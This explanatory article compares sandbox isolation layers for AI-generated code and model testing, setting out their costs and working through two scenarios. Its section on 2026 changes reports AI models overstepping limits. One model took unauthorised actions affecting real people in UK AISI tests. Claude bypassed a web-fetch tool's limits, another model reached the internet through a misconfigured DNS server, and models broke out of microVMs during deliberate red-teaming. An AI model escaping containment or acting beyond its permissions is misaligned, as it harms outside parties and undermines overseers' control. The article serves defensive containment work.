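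Code in a sandbox can also leak data through the text that the sandbox returns to the model, if that text later reaches a customer or a web page. An operator who cannot prevent this has to keep keys where the code cannot access them.

Communication between instances of a model is harmless when they are working together on one task, but it is a problem for an experiment that assumes each instance found its answer alone. Such an experiment needs separate physical machines, storage and network services. Separate virtual machines are not enough, because instances can still communicate through the cache channel that Tom's Hardware reported.

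### What each layer costs

The best-known figures for microVMs come from *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by AWS engineers. It reported that a Firecracker microVM started running application code within 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory, and that one host could create up to 150 of them per second. For gVisor, *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long as normal and opening files took up to 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked both mechanisms, so these figures probably overstate the current slowdown.

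| Layer | Time to start | Memory | Other costs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | A few milliseconds | A few megabytes | Careful management of a small number of hardware keys | Cloudflare, 2026 |
| Process for each customer | Longer than an isolate | More than an isolate | Up to ten times the processor use, on Cloudflare's workload | Cloudflare, undated |
| Container | Hundreds of milliseconds | Hundreds of megabytes | Shared kernel to keep patched | Cloudflare, 2026 |
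| gVisor | A container's, plus its own kernel's | A container's, plus its own kernel's | Slower system calls and file access | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| Firecracker microVM | Under 125 milliseconds | Under 5 megabytes, plus the guest's own memory | A guest kernel to maintain | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Dedicated host | A virtual machine's, once the customer has the host | A whole machine | Payment for capacity that stands idle | Follows from the design |

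The rows are not directly comparable. Cloudflare sells isolates, and its container figures describe a rival product. AWS's memory figure excludes what the guest uses, while Cloudflare's container figure probably includes a language runtime and the customer's program. A microVM running the same software as a container will use at least as much memory.

Density shows the difference better. Take a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, isolates of 3 megabytes, and microVMs that each give their guest 128 megabytes. The server has room for

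256,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 85,000 isolates, or 256,000 ÷ (128 + 5) ≈ 1,900 microVMs.

These sizes are only examples, but a more than fortyfold gap explains why a company with many small customers is reluctant to give up isolates.

How much the startup time matters depends on the task. If starting a sandbox takes *s* seconds and the task takes *d* seconds, startup takes up a share of

*s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

of the total. For a task of 10 milliseconds, an isolate that starts in 5 milliseconds uses a third of the time on startup, and a microVM that starts in 125 milliseconds uses 93%. For a task that lasts an hour, the microVM's share is less than a hundredth of one per cent. An operator can also keep some microVMs running in advance, which trades memory for speed. Abhishek Bhardwaj, the OpenAI engineer whose talk The Stack reported, had such techniques in mind when arguing that security should come first: "System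 tricks can cover performance issues, but they cannot hide security breaches."

### Advice from vendors and from RAND

Processor makers and cloud providers mostly advise operators on how to run an isolation layer safely once they have chosen it. For example, AWS's setup instructions for Firecracker microVM hosts recommend turning off hyperthreading and the merging of identical memory pages. Operators who use microVMs but skip those steps get less protection than they might expect. An operator who relies on protection keys also has to choose the processor carefully, since older chips may not enforce the keys during speculative execution.

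V8's recommendation to use separate processes carries more weight because it comes from the sandbox's developers. Their advice allows untrusted code to run in V8, but not in the same process as anything sensitive, which rules out most designs that run many customers' code in one process.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, defines five security levels, ranging from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states. Measures for the highest level include completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world.

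A bandwidth limit implements Lampson's second proposal in hardware. A connection limited to 10,000 bits per second would take about five years to transmit the weights of a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, but only a fortieth of a second to transmit a 256-bit key.

RAND's work dealt mainly with people who steal weights, by hacking or by recruiting an insider. It gives operators a strong reason to keep a model's scripts off any machine that holds weights, but it does not address whether to run those scripts in an isolate or a microVM.

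### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

After the July incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By the end of August it had moved its riskiest cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and retired some internal services that different workloads had shared.

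Anthropic now expects its outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, unless a test requires the internet. It also expects them to check that the sandbox meets this requirement before every evaluation, and to first have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. These precautions are sensible because Anthropic's review of its own evaluations had found several badly configured sandboxes, but no case of a model breaking through a sandbox's boundary to outside systems.

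OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced similar changes. OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for software that a model could compromise through its output, such as a program that reads the model's answers. It designed its network controls so that taking over one program or supporting service does not by itself give an attacker access to the internet. The strictest rules apply to cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. The company reported great cost and delay, and had not yet moved a significant number of its workloads to the new environments.

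Both companies then came to oppose live internet access. The change had started with outside testers. In 9 of UK AISI's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice in such tests. This is no longer its standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

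In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has now stopped live web access in its internal evaluations.

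On 23 October, OpenAI replaced live internet access with a stored copy of the web in the training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). A month earlier, one of its models had reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server (which looks up website addresses), and OpenAI had suspended its main training for almost two weeks. OpenAI concedes that complete isolation is not yet feasible because some of the processes around training still need outside connections, so "offline" here means only that the model has no permitted route to the internet.

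OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new arrangement, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some of the models escaped from microVMs by combining several bugs. OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and two projects that run containers, so other operators benefit too. The escapes are the best published evidence that a microVM alone is not enough for the most capable models. Because they came from an enormous, deliberate effort, we can infer little from them about how often a model would escape during ordinary work.

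### Where people disagree

Cloudflare's engineers want to use isolates, strengthened by hardware keys, for short tasks. Their best argument is that it is practical to discard an isolate after each task, which leaves nothing for the next task to find. Comparing only the barriers would miss this benefit. Whether it outweighs the isolate's weaker barrier depends on what else is in the process. Chrome's developers assumed that hostile code could read everything in the process, and an operator can assume the same. If that exposure would be only a nuisance, isolates are a reasonable choice.

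Bhardwaj recommends microVMs as the default because they leave more barriers between an attacker and the host. A container shares the host's kernel, so code that takes over that kernel has taken over the host. A microVM has its own kernel, and code that takes it over still has to get through the hypervisor, through the program that runs the virtual machine, or through one of the few devices that program emulates. Bhardwaj considered escape from a microVM much harder, but not impossible. Trail of Bits' experiment, in which a model escaped from a standard virtual machine but not from Firecracker, is consistent with this view, though OpenAI's later tests show how far a determined effort can get.

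A microVM adds little overhead to any task longer than a few seconds, so it is the right default for agents that install software and work for minutes or hours. The case for using one is weaker for code that finishes in milliseconds.

Unlike patching, using a dedicated or offline machine protects against even undiscovered attacks, because it removes the shared cache or network cable they would rely on. But dedicated machines sit idle part of the time, and a test without the internet may not show what a model would do with it. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realistic testing against its risks. A stored copy of the web is a compromise, since a model can read pages but cannot change anything on a real site. It isn't suitable for testing how a model deals with live systems, and building imitations of those systems takes work.

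Others would use a language-level sandbox only as an inner layer, as Cloudflare recommends to developers who run workerd, the open-source version of its runtime. The inner and outer layers tend to fail for different reasons. If hostile code breaks the inner layer with probability *p* and the outer one with probability *q*, and the failures are independent, it gets through both with probability *pq*. With *p* = 10% and *q* = 1%, that probability is 0.1%.

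Multiplying the two layers' escape probabilities overstates the protection if one processor flaw defeats both. The calculation also covers only escape to the host. A Spectre-class attack can read a secret stored beside the inner sandbox by defeating the inner layer alone, so the operator should put nothing valuable there. If the operator does this, an inner sandbox is well worth its small overhead. Harmless tasks don't always need an outer layer, which may cost more than anything it protects.

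### One service and one laboratory

A company and a laboratory could both buy the same sandbox to run code written by an AI model. The company's customers describe small office chores to a chatbot, and the model writes a script for each request. Each script fetches a few records from the customer's accounts, runs for 50 milliseconds and returns a result. The company runs a million of these scripts a day. The laboratory is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, in 1,000 runs of three hours each.

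| Question | Script service | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets and systems within reach | Customers' records and access keys | The laboratory's own network, and any outside system the code can contact |
| Others on the hardware | Many customers who do not know one another | Nobody, if the laboratory chooses |
| Running time | 50 milliseconds, many times a day | Three hours at a stretch |
| Route out | The customer's own accounts, and the result | Text returned to the model |
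| Separate instances | No need to prevent communication within one customer's account | Each run should be independent |

The service does about 14 hours of useful computing a day (a million scripts at 50 milliseconds each). If starting a sandbox keeps a processor core busy throughout, starting a new isolate for every script, at 5 milliseconds each, would add 1.4 hours a day. Starting a new microVM for every script, at 125 milliseconds each, would add 35 hours and more than triple the total processor time.

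The service mainly needs to separate customers from one another, so it can give each active customer one microVM, rather than one per script, and run that customer's scripts in isolates inside it. A script that used a side channel to read its whole process would find only that customer's data. With 500 customers active at once and 133 megabytes for each microVM, this takes about 67 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one server.

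Cloudflare could not as easily give each customer a separate process, because keeping 20,000 customers ready on every machine would take 2.7 terabytes. A platform like this has to share processes among customers. It can still keep the access keys in a separate service, close the scripts' network connections, and refuse work that involves data too valuable to expose.

The laboratory has no reason to accept an isolate as the outer boundary. Startup time hardly matters, because a thousand microVMs take about two minutes in total to start, compared with 3,000 hours of testing. The laboratory also doesn't need to fit many runs on one machine, since it has few runs and would rather keep them apart.

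A long run of a model in development also carries different risks from a short script. OpenAI points out that models in its research environments, unlike the released models customers use, may not have completed their safety training. Anthropic says that cybersecurity tests encourage a model to be persistent and to look for ways around obstacles. In three hours, a model can try something, read the error and try again, while a 50-millisecond script gets one attempt before the service deletes it.

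The laboratory should therefore use machines that it doesn't share and that hold no model weights, run each test in a microVM on them, and deliver software packages in advance as read-only files. The only connection the sandbox needs is to the model. If the results have to be independent, each host should run one test at a time. Ten hosts would then finish in 12.5 days and forty in about three. That is a real expense, but OpenAI lost almost two weeks of its main training because of one misconfigured server.

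These answers depend on the work rather than the kind of organisation. If the service lets its agents work for hours in a full Linux environment, with a customer's passwords and an open internet connection, it takes on most of the laboratory's risks. It also loses its reason for avoiding microVMs, since a startup delay of an eighth of a second doesn't matter in a task that lasts hours. A laboratory that only needs to check whether a model's sorting function gives the right answer can run the function in WebAssembly, on a machine with nothing else on it, and delete the sandbox afterwards.
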